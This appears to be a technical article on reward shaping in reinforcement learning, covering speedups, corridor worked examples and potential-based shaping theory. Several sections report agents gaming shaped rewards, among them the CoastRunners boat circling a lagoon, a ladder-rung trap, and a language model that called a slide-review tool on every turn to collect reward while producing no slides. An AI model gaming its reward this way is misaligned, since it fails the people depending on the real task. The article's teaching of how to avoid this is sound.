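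In a separate test, Laud rewarded the agent for the change in the true value function, which reduces the horizon to 1. After two million moves, the agent had found routes within a few hundred steps of the best. Without shaping, it needed about 19 million moves to find any route shorter than 5,000 steps. The setting was deliberately difficult, with large random errors in the agent's starting estimates. The result is also close to an upper limit on what shaping can do, because anyone who knew the true value function would not need to train an agent.

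### Three ways to be faster

Laud tested each policy by running it ten times and counting the steps to the goal, leaving the shaping rewards out of the score. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that classical shaping still uses the original objective for evaluation. But many training programs plot the reward the agent receives, and a curve of shaped reward can't be compared with a curve of sparse reward.

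The original corridor shows why. A robot that receives only the task's reward and always moves right has a return of 0.39, the highest possible. Suppose a second robot also earns 0.1 for each move to the right. If it steps right, left, right, left for ever, its discounted bonuses add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.53. Because its return includes these bonuses, its learning curve would be above the first robot's even though it never reaches cell 10. Walking straight to the goal would earn the second robot 1.04, so the bonus has not changed which of these two behaviours is better.

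A comparison on the task metric can still answer at least three different questions:

- How many steps does the agent take to succeed for the first time? Shaping can help a great deal here by leading the agent to a goal that it would rarely find by chance.
- How many steps does it take to reach a fixed level, such as 90% success? This also covers the time that the agent needs to turn occasional success into reliable success.
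- How well does it perform at the end of training? A large gap here may mean that one reward leads to a better policy, or only that the experimenter stopped before the slower agent had caught up.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) shows that the apparent benefit of shaping depends on how it is measured. The agent has to complete three subtasks in order, and the shaping reward guides it from each one to the next. With shaping, the agent converged in 75 episodes. Without it, the agent's average score for satisfying the specification was only 5.67% after the same number of episodes, but it reached a similar maximum with much more training. The task would therefore seem nearly impossible without shaping if the experiment stopped at 75 episodes, but shaping would seem to make almost no difference if only the best scores were compared.

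Shaping can also bring the first success forward without making later learning much faster. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a paper on learning to control a pole on a cart, compares runs with and without a shaping term, changing only the cost function. With shaping, the agent had found good policies by episode 70. In five runs without it, learning was much slower on average, but once an agent had seen the goal, its costs fell about as quickly as they did with shaping. Shaping seems to have mainly shortened the search for the goal. That saves a lot of time on real equipment, and the paper advises against learning from scratch without shaping when interaction time matters.

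The measured speedup also depends on whether experience is counted in episodes or steps. In Laud's grid, an untrained agent may wander for thousands of steps in one episode, while a trained one finishes in about 250. Counting episodes would treat these as equal amounts of experience, so Laud counted steps. The choice makes little difference for the walker, whose episodes all last about 30 actions.

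A full account would also include the experience the designer used to develop the shaping function. If someone tries ten shaping functions and reports the fastest, the experience from the other nine runs should be counted too. The learning rate should be tuned just as carefully for the sparse reward, because a rate that suits large rewards at every step may be wrong for a single reward at the end.

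### The same task with two rewards

A comparison from materials science measures both learning speed and final performance. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026) train an agent to align crystals for scattering experiments. At each step, the agent receives an image of the pattern the crystal makes in an X-ray beam and chooses how far to turn the crystal about each of two axes, up to ten degrees. It succeeds when it brings the crystal within five degrees of a target orientation.

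Their dense reward at step t is

Rₜ = 100 × (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)/(d₀√t)

where dₜ is the angle between the crystal and the nearest target. Progress earns a payment, which is larger early in the episode, and success within 50 steps earns another 100. In the sparse version, the agent loses 1 at every step and receives 100 for success. Oppliger and colleagues compared the two on a simulated cubic crystal, using five runs with different random seeds. Training was slower with the sparse reward, but by the end the agent performed as well as with the dense one.

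The paper plots success rate and episode length as well as reward, which makes the comparison possible because the two rewards give different totals for the same behaviour. An agent that starts 50 degrees from the target and reaches it in five steps of ten degrees collects about 165 under the dense reward and 95 under the sparse one. The sparse reward probably worked because success was not very rare. A cubic crystal has several equivalent target orientations, and the agent had up to 50 large turns to come within five degrees of one.

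Robot hands are a harder case. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) reports that two established baseline methods, which combine reinforcement learning with existing recordings of movement, could not learn the task from a sparse reward alone. With a hand-designed dense reward, their success rates were 19% and 38%, the second with a reported spread of 22 percentage points either way. The dense reward made learning possible, but there is no meaningful speed-up factor because the sparse runs never reached a level that could serve as a reference.

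*Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) measures how much of a baseline method's disadvantage comes from sparse rewards. In two tasks where a robot arm has to reach a target, the baseline did much worse than the paper's own method. The experimenters then trained the baseline on a dense reward, the negative distance to the target, but still scored it in the original environment, which kept the training reward separate from the score. Over eight random seeds, the gap between the methods shrank by a factor of 3.6, so sparse rewards accounted for roughly 70% of the original gap. The experiment compares performance after training and doesn't directly measure learning speed.

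### When the extra reward gains little or does harm

An agent that already succeeds fairly often has less to gain from a shaped reward. *DenseReward* (2026) describes a model that estimates how far a robot has progressed through a task. The experimenters added the model's score, a number between 0 and 1 for every five actions, to the usual reward for success, scaling the scores so that their total was comparable to the success reward. This produced "competitive or improved performance" compared with the success reward alone, which suggests a modest and uneven gain. The robot policy had already learned from demonstrations of the tasks, so it probably needed little help finding its first successes.

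When a designer knows that a quantity matters to a task, letting the agent observe it may help more than adding it to the reward. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) examines tasks in which a robot has to reach a position and stay there. It finds that standard reinforcement learning methods do just as well without the velocity penalty that designers often add to keep the robot from arriving too fast and overshooting. But performance fell considerably when the agent could no longer observe velocity. Classical methods that optimise a trajectory directly do need the velocity terms, so designers may have carried the habit over from them.

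Extra rewards can also get the agent stuck. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) compares rewards on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Agents with only a success reward struggled to learn reliably. But the expert-written dense reward caused a problem in the drawer-opening task. It gives the gripper reward for being close to the handle, and the gripper can get close by pressing against the handle from the outside, where it can't pull the drawer open. To open the drawer, the robot first has to move away and lose some of that reward.

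*RECREG* (2026), a paper on agents that must obey safety rules while they learn, reports mixed results for two shaping schemes in a grid world. Both schemes use potential functions, which in theory leave the best policy unchanged. With the paper's own learning method, one scheme made learning more stable and led to the best policy, while the other made it slightly less stable and led to a worse policy. With a different learning method, both schemes led the agent to settle on the safest possible behaviour and earn no reward.

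## How can a helpful hint change the task?

An agent trained on a shaped reward learns to maximise the sum of the task reward and the hint reward, without distinguishing between them. If a behaviour gains more hint reward than it loses in task reward, it has a higher return than doing the task as intended, so training pushes the agent towards it.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On a circle with a 20-metre radius, a bicycle gets about 40 metres closer to a distant goal during one half of each lap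 and about 40 metres farther away during the other half. Since only the first half affected the reward, the agent earned reward on every lap without getting any closer to the goal overall.

Klassen illustrates the problem with a short row of states. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. Moving forward and then back therefore gives a net reward of 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough will collect more reward than the goal gives.

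### How large a bonus is too large?

With discounting, the answer depends on the size of the bonus. Suppose the robot in the corridor earns a bonus b for every move to the right, as well as the reward of 1 for reaching cell 10. In cell 9 it can finish, which is worth 1 + b. Or it can step back to cell 8, return to cell 9, and repeat this for ever, which is worth

γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb/(1 − γ²)

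The loop is worth more than finishing when

b > (1 − γ²)/(γ² + γ − 1)

One extra trip to cell 8 and back adds a discounted bonus of γb and delays the finish by two steps. The delay reduces the value of the final reward by a fraction 1 − γ², which shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1. The table gives the values for a bonus of 0.1, along with the bonus at which looping becomes more rewarding than finishing.

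| Discount factor | Finishing, b = 0.1 | Looping for ever, b = 0.1 | Loop wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.47 | b = 0.268 |
| 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.97 | b = 0.114 |
| 0.99 | 1.10 | 4.97 | b = 0.021 |

A bonus of 0.1 is harmless at γ = 0.95, but at γ = 0.99 the best policy is to walk straight to cell 9, one move from the goal, and then go back and forth between cells 8 and 9 forever. Raising γ to help the robot plan further ahead could therefore break a bonus that had worked.

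The limit on b is proportional to the reward for finishing. If the reward for reaching cell 10 were 10 instead of 1, b could safely be as high as about 0.2 at γ = 0.99. A bonus for entering cell 5, the halfway mark, has a similar limit if the robot can collect it on every visit. Above 0.019 at γ = 0.99, stepping in and out of cell 5 earns more than going on to the goal. If the robot can collect the bonus only once, it gains nothing by returning to the cell. Subtracting b for each move to the left also removes the gain from going back and forth, which is the idea behind shaping with potential functions.

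### Rewards the agent can collect again

The best-known example of a repeatable bonus comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people assume the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for getting round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on that score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

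Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. This describes the points' effect fairly, but OpenAI did not add them. They were the game's own score, which OpenAI's researchers had assumed would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The targets may well have been an adequate hint for human players, who already wanted to finish.

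An agent can also get stuck just short of the goal, as the robot does in cell 9. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A learned model supplied the agent's reward, and tended to give it for situations where points were likely to follow as well as for the points themselves. The agent had to use a ladder to fetch a key and complete the level. It stayed on the top rung instead, because it could reach that rung repeatedly, whereas completing the level would have ended the game and all further reward.

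In *Learning to Present* (2026), a language model trained to make slides with software tools could earn the same bonus repeatedly by calling a tool that reviewed the slides, because the tool returned a success signal whatever state they were in. Late in training, the model called this tool on all 35 of its turns, produced no slides and received a total reward of 0.35. That is only 0.01 per turn, but the tools that did useful work could fail and incur negative rewards. A much earlier version, from step 200, had performed well enough for the researchers to select it for evaluation, so further training on the same reward made the model worse at the task.

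### Completing a step without getting closer

A bonus for an intermediate step requires a test of whether the agent has completed that step, and the agent may pass the test without completing the step. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm never learned the task when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, so they added smaller rewards for bringing the fingers to the brick and for grasping it. They counted the brick as grasped when it was 3 cm above the table, reasoning that it must then be in the gripper.

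One draft of these rewards measured height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. Going back to a reward for the finished stack would have removed the loophole, but the arm had learned nothing from that reward.

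Popov and colleagues report another failure, in which the arm held the brick and did not stack it because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. In their final design, the arm earns up to 0.5 per step for holding the brick near the right place and 1 per step once the brick is stacked. If letting go meant five steps with no reward, the arm would lose at most 2.5, then earn at least 0.5 more per step than it would by holding on. It would recover the loss within five steps of stacking the brick, in an episode of 150 steps.

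In the flipped-brick case, the hint may have made stacking harder to learn without changing which behaviour was best. The final design gives only 0.25 per step for a basic grasp, and if the failed version gave similar rewards, stacking was still by far the best behaviour. The drawer-opening robot had a similar problem, since it had to give up some reward before it could get hold of the handle. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, argues that such traps are much more common than rewards whose best solution is the wrong one. His example is a simulated two-legged runner that learned to move forward on its back, probably because it had first learned to fall forward and then to do a backflip.

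Better exploration may get an agent out of a trap, but it won't help if the reward ranks the wrong behaviour first. It may even do harm. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm can find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss.

### Keeping to the middle of the track

Some hints encourage a habit that is good for a beginner and limits an expert. Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to drive in a realistic rally game using only the view from the front of the car and its speed. An earlier reward from other researchers was v cos α, where v is the car's speed and α is the angle between its heading and the road. This did not stop the car from sliding along the guard rail, which runs in the same direction as the road. Jaritz and colleagues therefore subtracted the distance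 d from the middle of the road:

R = v(cos α − d)

The agent learned faster with this penalty, and in a comparison on one track its collisions fell from 9.2 to 2.3 per kilometre. Its average speed also fell, from 106.3 to 91.4 km/h. Some of that loss comes from driving more carefully. But Jaritz and colleagues observe that the car does not follow the best racing line, which would, for example, take turns on the inside. They say this is because the network doesn't anticipate what is coming and because the car "will always try to remain in the track center."

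Under this formula, a car driving parallel to the road earns v(1 − d) at each step, so when d is 0.2 it must go 25% faster than a car in the middle to earn the same reward. Jaritz and colleagues also tried penalising distance only once the car had left its lane, which gave it more freedom to choose a line. This version did worst of the three distance penalties they tested. They think this is probably because a partly flat reward gives the learning algorithm less to follow. The constant pull towards the centre may therefore help a car that is still learning to drive, even though it limits one that already drives well.

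In *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021) varied the reference line in a simulator of small race cars. One of their rewards increases with speed along this line and decreases with distance from it. Laps without obstacles took 9.5 seconds when the line was the centre of the track and 8.5 seconds when it was the path with the least curvature. This seems to confirm that following the centre line slows a car down.

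Another of their results makes the comparison less convincing. A reward for progress along the line, with no penalty for leaving it, produced laps of 8.5 seconds with the centre line and 9.6 with the low-curvature path. These rewards add up to 0.5 over any completed lap, wherever the car drives, so the choice of line should have made little difference. Since lap times still differed by 1.1 seconds, chance in training could also explain some of the one-second gap in the other comparison.

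Evans and colleagues also penalised steering, hoping the car would learn smooth paths that need little of it. The car appeared to minimise its steering from one moment to the next, which kept it in the middle of the track and made it take corners badly. Its laps took 9.8 seconds, slower than with any other reward meant to encourage racing but faster than the 10.7 seconds with no such reward.

### When doing nothing scores best

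Penalties can make it profitable to avoid the task altogether. A reward for a walking robot often combines a payment for moving at the required speed with penalties for undesirable kinds of movement. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a four-legged robot may learn to stand still, because this satisfies several of the penalties at once. The researchers' solution was to train on

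r = (reward for speed) − k × (penalties)

and raise k slowly from 0 to 1. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) had used a similar schedule to prevent an "initial tendency to stand still". Knox and colleagues suggest the same approach for collision penalties in driving, where a high penalty can leave an unskilled car parked. Phasing in the penalties makes sense if a skilled robot incurs few of them, so that walking is the best policy at full strength and standing still is only the easiest one for a beginner. If the full penalties outweighed the reward for even the best walking, the schedule would only postpone the problem.

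The extreme case is a reward made up entirely of penalties. *RLVP* (2026) combines penalties for bad steps with a reward for the outcome. When it left out the outcome reward, task success fell to zero with every random seed. The agent could get the highest possible reward while doing nothing useful, since the reward didn't depend on finishing the task.

Discounting can also encourage an agent to delay acting. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a walking robot is rewarded for reaching a target only at the end of the episode, but it incurs penalties throughout, and these are larger when it walks. With γ = 0.99, delaying a movement by 100 steps reduces the weight of its penalty to 37%, while the final reward arrives at the same time either way. The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run, so the researchers added a small penalty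 for waiting far from the target. Lowering γ, which made the bonus safer in the corridor, would make waiting even more attractive here.

If the agent can end the episode, it can escape the penalties that way. Irpan retells a colleague's story about an agent learning to navigate a room. Negative rewards were common, positive ones were hard to reach, and leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty. The agent learned to leave as quickly as possible. Irpan notes that this account is second-hand, but there is better evidence for the mechanism. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) finds that ending episodes early in an inverted pendulum balancing task can create false optima when rewards can be negative.

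*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If all of its rewards are negative, the agent tries to end its existence at once, and if none are negative, it avoids doing so. Subtracting 1 from rewards that range from 0 to 1 therefore changes ending its existence from the worst outcome to the best.

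The distance penalty proposed for the corridor has this weakness. Say the robot receives a penalty of p after each move for every cell between it and the goal. In the original corridor this is harmless, because reaching cell 10 is the only way to end the penalties. But suppose there is also a hole to the left of cell 0 that ends the episode without a penalty. With γ = 0.95, walking to the goal gives a discounted reward of 0.63 for arriving, minus 39.5p in discounted penalties. If p is more than about 0.016, the robot gets a higher return by stepping into the hole on its first move.

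*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* describes two common remedies, a penalty for ending the episode early and a bonus for every step the agent stays alive. The bonus suits a pendulum, whose task is to stay upright, but in the corridor it would give the robot a reason never to finish. With γ = 0.99 and no distance penalty, a bonus of just over 0.01 per step makes wandering forever worth more than reaching cell 10.

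### Which errors are easy to see?

Anyone who watches a few episodes will notice a boat circling in a lagoon, a robot that doesn't walk or a brick lying upside down. These behaviours also score very badly on the task metric. Designers who see such behaviour usually change the reward, and Knox and colleagues suggest this may be why they found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in published work on driving.

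The rally car's habit is much easier to miss. With the centre penalty, the car learned faster and hit fewer things, so the hint looked like a success. Jaritz and colleagues could tell that the penalty made the car drive more slowly because they had also trained a car without it, and they could recognise the poor line because racing drivers had already found a better one. Without such comparisons, a designer might assume that 91 km/h was the best the car could do. Knox and colleagues think this kind of error may be worse than a catastrophic one, because a hint can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and the designer may notice only the faster learning.

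## Can knowledge be added without changing which behaviour is best?

In their 1999 paper, Ng, Harada and Russell give a general rule for adding hints that an agent can't exploit by going back and forth. The designer gives every state s a score, Φ(s), which is its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives a shaping reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. A move to a state with a higher potential usually earns something, and a move back costs something. Ng and colleagues proved that the policies with the highest return are the same with this extra reward as without it, whatever potentials the designer picks. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with an earlier version of the result, from 1975.

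### Why the extra reward cancels out

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. Every state between the first and the last cancels in the same way, which leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the end state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, so the agent's shaped return is its return on the original task minus the potential of the state it started in. Since the agent doesn't choose where it starts, every policy loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. The same holds in a task that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) then shrinks towards zero as n grows.

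The cancellation happens in every sequence of states, so it also holds on average when actions have random outcomes. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return with shaping also falls 0.05 short without it, which matters because training rarely finds the exact best policy. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare potentials to conservative fields in physics. Under gravity, for example, the potential energy a hiker gains depends only on the starting and ending heights, so a round trip gains nothing.

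Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. As Parr summarises it in his lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), any shaping reward that does not have this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. Such a reward can still be harmless in other environments. A bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right was harmless in the corridor at γ = 0.95 but not at γ = 0.99, and the designer could only know this by working out the returns. A potential is safe without that calculation, even if the designer doesn't know where the agent's actions lead.

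### The corridor with a potential

In the corridor, the designer can set Φ to the cell number divided by 10, except in cell 10, where the episode ends and Φ is 0. With γ = 0.95, some of the rewards are:

| Move | Shaping reward | With the task's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.95 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 8 to 9 | 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 9 to 8 | 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.14 | −0.14 |
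| 9 to 10 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | 0.1 |

A robot that steps from cell 9 to cell 8 and back now earns −0.14 + 0.95 × 0.055, or about −0.088. If it then finishes, the delay reduces the value of the final 0.1 to about 0.09, so its total is 0.0025. Finishing at once would have earned 0.1, which is 0.0975 more. The same detour loses exactly as much in the original task, where it reduces the value of the final reward from 1 to 0.9025.

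The robot that walks straight to the goal has a return of 0.63, the same as without shaping, because cell 0 has a potential of zero. But 0.57 of that now comes from the first nine moves, so the robot is rewarded for its progress much earlier.

The halfway mark can also be rewarded safely. If cells 5 to 9 have a potential of 0.5 and the others have none, the robot gains 0.475 by entering cell 5 and loses 0.5 by going back to cell 4. It loses 0.025 with each move between cells 5 and 9, and loses the 0.5 when it finishes. With an ordinary one-time bonus, the robot would keep the reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time bonuses prevent repeated collection but can still change which route scores best. For example, if a shortcut to cell 10 bypassed cell 5, the ordinary bonus might lead the robot to take the longer route, but the potential would not.

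### Why the end state needs a potential of zero

The proof leaves a term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which depends on the state where the episode ends, and the agent can influence which state that is. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with zero potential, entering the first yields 100 + 10γ and entering the second yields 1,000γ. For any γ above about 0.1, the agent therefore prefers the state with no reward. Setting both end potentials to zero makes it prefer the first state again.

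Time limits can cause the same problem. Grześ shows that if a limit cuts an episode short, the state in which this happens counts as an end state and needs a potential of zero for that episode. Suppose the corridor's designer uses the cell number as the potential and stops every episode after 21 moves, but forgets to set the final potential to zero. A robot that walks to cell 9 and steps back and forth until time runs out then has a shaping return of 0.95²¹ × 9, or about 3.1, while finishing is worth only 0.63.

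The rule also explains why a bonus for every step can keep a robot from finishing. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that a constant bonus of c per step is the same as a constant potential of −c/(1 − γ), except that the end state should have a potential of zero. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the potential is −1, so the move that ends the episode would need a bonus of 1 to keep the best behaviour unchanged.

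### A potential as a set of starting estimates

Wiewiora found a second way to understand these rewards by comparing two Q-learning agents that go through the same experiences. The first receives the shaping reward as well as the task's reward, and starts with the estimates Q₀(s, a) in its table. The second receives only the task's reward, but its table starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that both agents make the same changes to their tables at every step.

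The proof is by induction. Before any learning, neither table has changed. Suppose the changes so far are equal, and both agents now move from s to s′. The second agent compares its old estimate for s, which includes Φ(s), with a new one that includes γΦ(s′). Its correction therefore contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping reward the first agent receives. Everything else in the two corrections is the same, so the changes stay equal.

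The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. An agent that chooses actions by comparing their values, as nearly all do, therefore behaves identically with either table.

In the corridor, using the potential is equivalent to starting both estimates in cell 4 at 0.4, both in cell 5 at 0.5, and so on. If the robot moves right from cell 4, the new estimate is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, so the entry for moving right goes up. If it moves left, the new estimate is 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, so that entry goes down. After trying either move once, the robot prefers to go right, long before any information arrives from cell 10.

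A potential therefore acts as advice that experience can overwrite. Bad advice doesn't change the final result, but overwriting it may take a long time. As Wiewiora warned about low starting estimates, a potential that is too low can make the search exponentially long. One that is too high is slow to correct. If the designer gives cell 0 a potential of 1,000 and the learning rate is 0.1, each bump against the wall reduces the estimate for moving left by at most half a percent. The robot would need about 1,400 bumps to bring it down to 1. Parr observes that a terrible potential does limited damage because the best policy is unchanged, but if the amount of training is fixed, it may end before the agent learns that policy.

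For a learner that stores its value estimates in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial estimates instead of changing the reward. This is harder with a neural network, because training it on one state also changes its estimates for others.

### The best potential can still teach slowly

The ideal potential is the true value function, V*. With shaping based on V*, every best action would earn zero on average and every other action would earn less, so the agent would only have to compare immediate rewards. In practice, a potential helps most when it approximates V* well, as with the value-based hints that Gupta and colleagues used to guide exploration.

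Müller and Kudenko found that even V* can fail to help. They used it as the potential in a 25 by 25 grid and varied Q-learning's starting estimates. When these were all −1 or all 1, Q-learning had not converged after 100,000 steps. When they were zero, it converged quickly but took longer to become reliable, and moving the starting value just 0.01 from zero fixed that delay. If the estimates start too high, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps several times. If they start too low, the first action it tries looks good even when it is a poor one.

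Adding a constant to the potential can have a similar effect. In the corridor, a designer might use minus the distance to the goal, divided by 10, instead of the cell number divided by 10. The two potentials differ by 1 in every cell before the goal and contain the same knowledge. But with the distance version, cell 0 has a potential of −1, so bumping into the wall there earns 0.95 × (−1) + 1 = 0.05. A robot whose estimates start at zero may keep bumping into the wall for some time. The best policy is still to walk to the goal, because the final move now earns 1.1.

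Müller and Kudenko use the starting estimates and the task's usual reward per step to calculate a constant to add to the potentials. With this constant, the first update raises an action's estimate exactly when γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is positive. In a grid test where only the goal gave a reward, each set of starting estimates had one constant that led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. When the task instead gave a reward of −1 per step, some runs with the calculated constant converged very quickly, but others got stuck returning to the place where the time limit had cut them off. The constant had made the potentials strongly negative, so ending an episode anywhere brought a large reward.

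Smoothly varying potentials have a further problem that no constant can fix. If Φ(s) is positive, an improvement smaller than (1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s) earns a negative shaping reward, because the discount subtracts more than the progress adds. For example, a robot that moved a quarter of a cell at a time would receive a shaping reward of about −0.02 for moving from cell 9 towards the goal.

Bahrpeyma asks separately whether the best policy for the shaped task is also best for the original task, and whether the shaped task is easier to solve. Theory covers the first question well and the second much less. The theorem also assumes that the task's original reward is correct. If circling in the lagoon was the boat's best policy in CoastRunners, it would still be the best policy after a potential was added to the score.

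### A humanoid learns to run

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested potentials on a much harder problem. They trained a neural network to control the ten leg joints of a simulated humanoid robot, which had to run and turn at commanded speeds. Their baseline reward covered this task and included general penalties for jerky movement, high torques and falling over.

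Jeon and colleagues then added three hints: keep the torso upright, keep the body at a height of 0.6 metres, and keep the legs symmetrical and pointing forward. In the direct version, the robot received a reward at every step for being close to these targets. In the potential-based version, the same formulas served as potentials, so the robot gained reward only for getting closer and lost reward for moving away. They trained each version ten times and compared them on the baseline reward alone.

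The potentials made learning only slightly faster and the final score slightly higher. The variance in results between runs was 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the baseline. Direct shaping's final score was slightly below the baseline's.

The two methods differed more when the weight of each hint was varied from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance was much more consistent with the potentials. With direct shaping, high weights led the robot to satisfy the hint but run less well. Rewarding an upright torso was particularly harmful, because a torso naturally sways and leans during a run. The height hint had a similar but smaller effect. The robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with direct shaping, almost exactly the designers' guess, compared with 0.639 metres with the potential.

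In this experiment, robots trained on the baseline alone often ran with their legs turned inward, which probably helped them stay up early in training but made them fall in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. The theorem guarantees only that a potential doesn't change which gait is best, so the potential seems to have helped by leading training to a better one of the gaits the network could have learned.

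In this comparison, Jeon and colleagues used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping term because training was unstable when it included the discount factor. They accepted that this gives up strict invariance. Leaving out the discount adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the invariant shaping term, so with their training discount of 0.99, the robot also received a direct reward of one hundredth of Φ(s′) at each step. The instability may arise because the robot acts 100 times a second, so its potential changes very little in one step and the discount can easily outweigh the progress.

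### Why do designers seldom use the safe form?

Parr tells students that after the 1999 paper "everybody changed how they do shaping." But Jeon and colleagues report that most successful work in robotics still uses direct rewards, and that studies of potentials have mostly used grids and other small problems. They recommend potentials mainly because the weights are easier to tune.

The gap probably has several causes. The safe form is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour only if the discount factor, end states and time limits are handled correctly. It may also speed up learning very little, as with the humanoid. And designers sometimes want a hint to change the final behaviour. A designer who wants a robot to run upright for its own sake can reward that directly, but adding a potential won't change which gait is best. In that case upright running is part of the task, and the designer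 should probably add it to the task metric.

Some advice is also hard to write as a score for states. For example, "don't steer sharply" is about actions, and a car can pass through the same positions with smooth or jerky steering. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues consider this a main obstacle in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). Researchers have extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, but the agent then has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates when it chooses an action, or the shaping can change its behaviour.

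### Advice that fades out

An earlier method tried to get around this obstacle by learning a potential from arbitrary advice during training. Its inventors believed that it left the best policy unchanged if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the proof was wrong because the bias in the agent's estimates comes from the current potential, not the initial one. When they tested the method in a two-by-two grid with advice that led away from the goal, the agent never learned the best route, even with more exploration. Correcting the formula solved this, but then good advice slowed the agent down.

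Their own solution is to leave the reward alone and fade out the advice. The agent learns one set of estimates, Q, from the task's reward and another, A, from the advice. It then picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the advice has no direct influence. In the tiny grid, the agent found the best route despite the bad advice. In a grid of 20 by 20 cells and in a pole-balancing task, good advice made learning faster than it was without any.

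How quickly the advice fades matters, and Behboudian and colleagues set the speed according to whether the advice was good or bad. In the tiny grid, they faded out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose the speed this way in advance.

Designers can fade out a shaping reward by training on R + wF and gradually lowering w to zero. The schedule for walking robots did the reverse, phasing penalties in. Once w reaches zero, the agent is training on the task's reward alone, so the shaping reward no longer affects which policy is best. But a neural network may keep habits it formed earlier. If a rally car has learned to stay in the middle of the track because it was penalised for leaving it, it would still have to discover the racing line after the penalty was gone, and by then it may be exploring very little.

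### Potentials from vision and language models

Recent work tries to get the knowledge for a potential from a pretrained model. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show a small vision-language model pairs of images of a simulated robot arm and ask which image is closer to the goal. They train a network on the answers and use its score as the potential, which they update as training continues. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, work after the original theorem has extended it to potentials that change over time.

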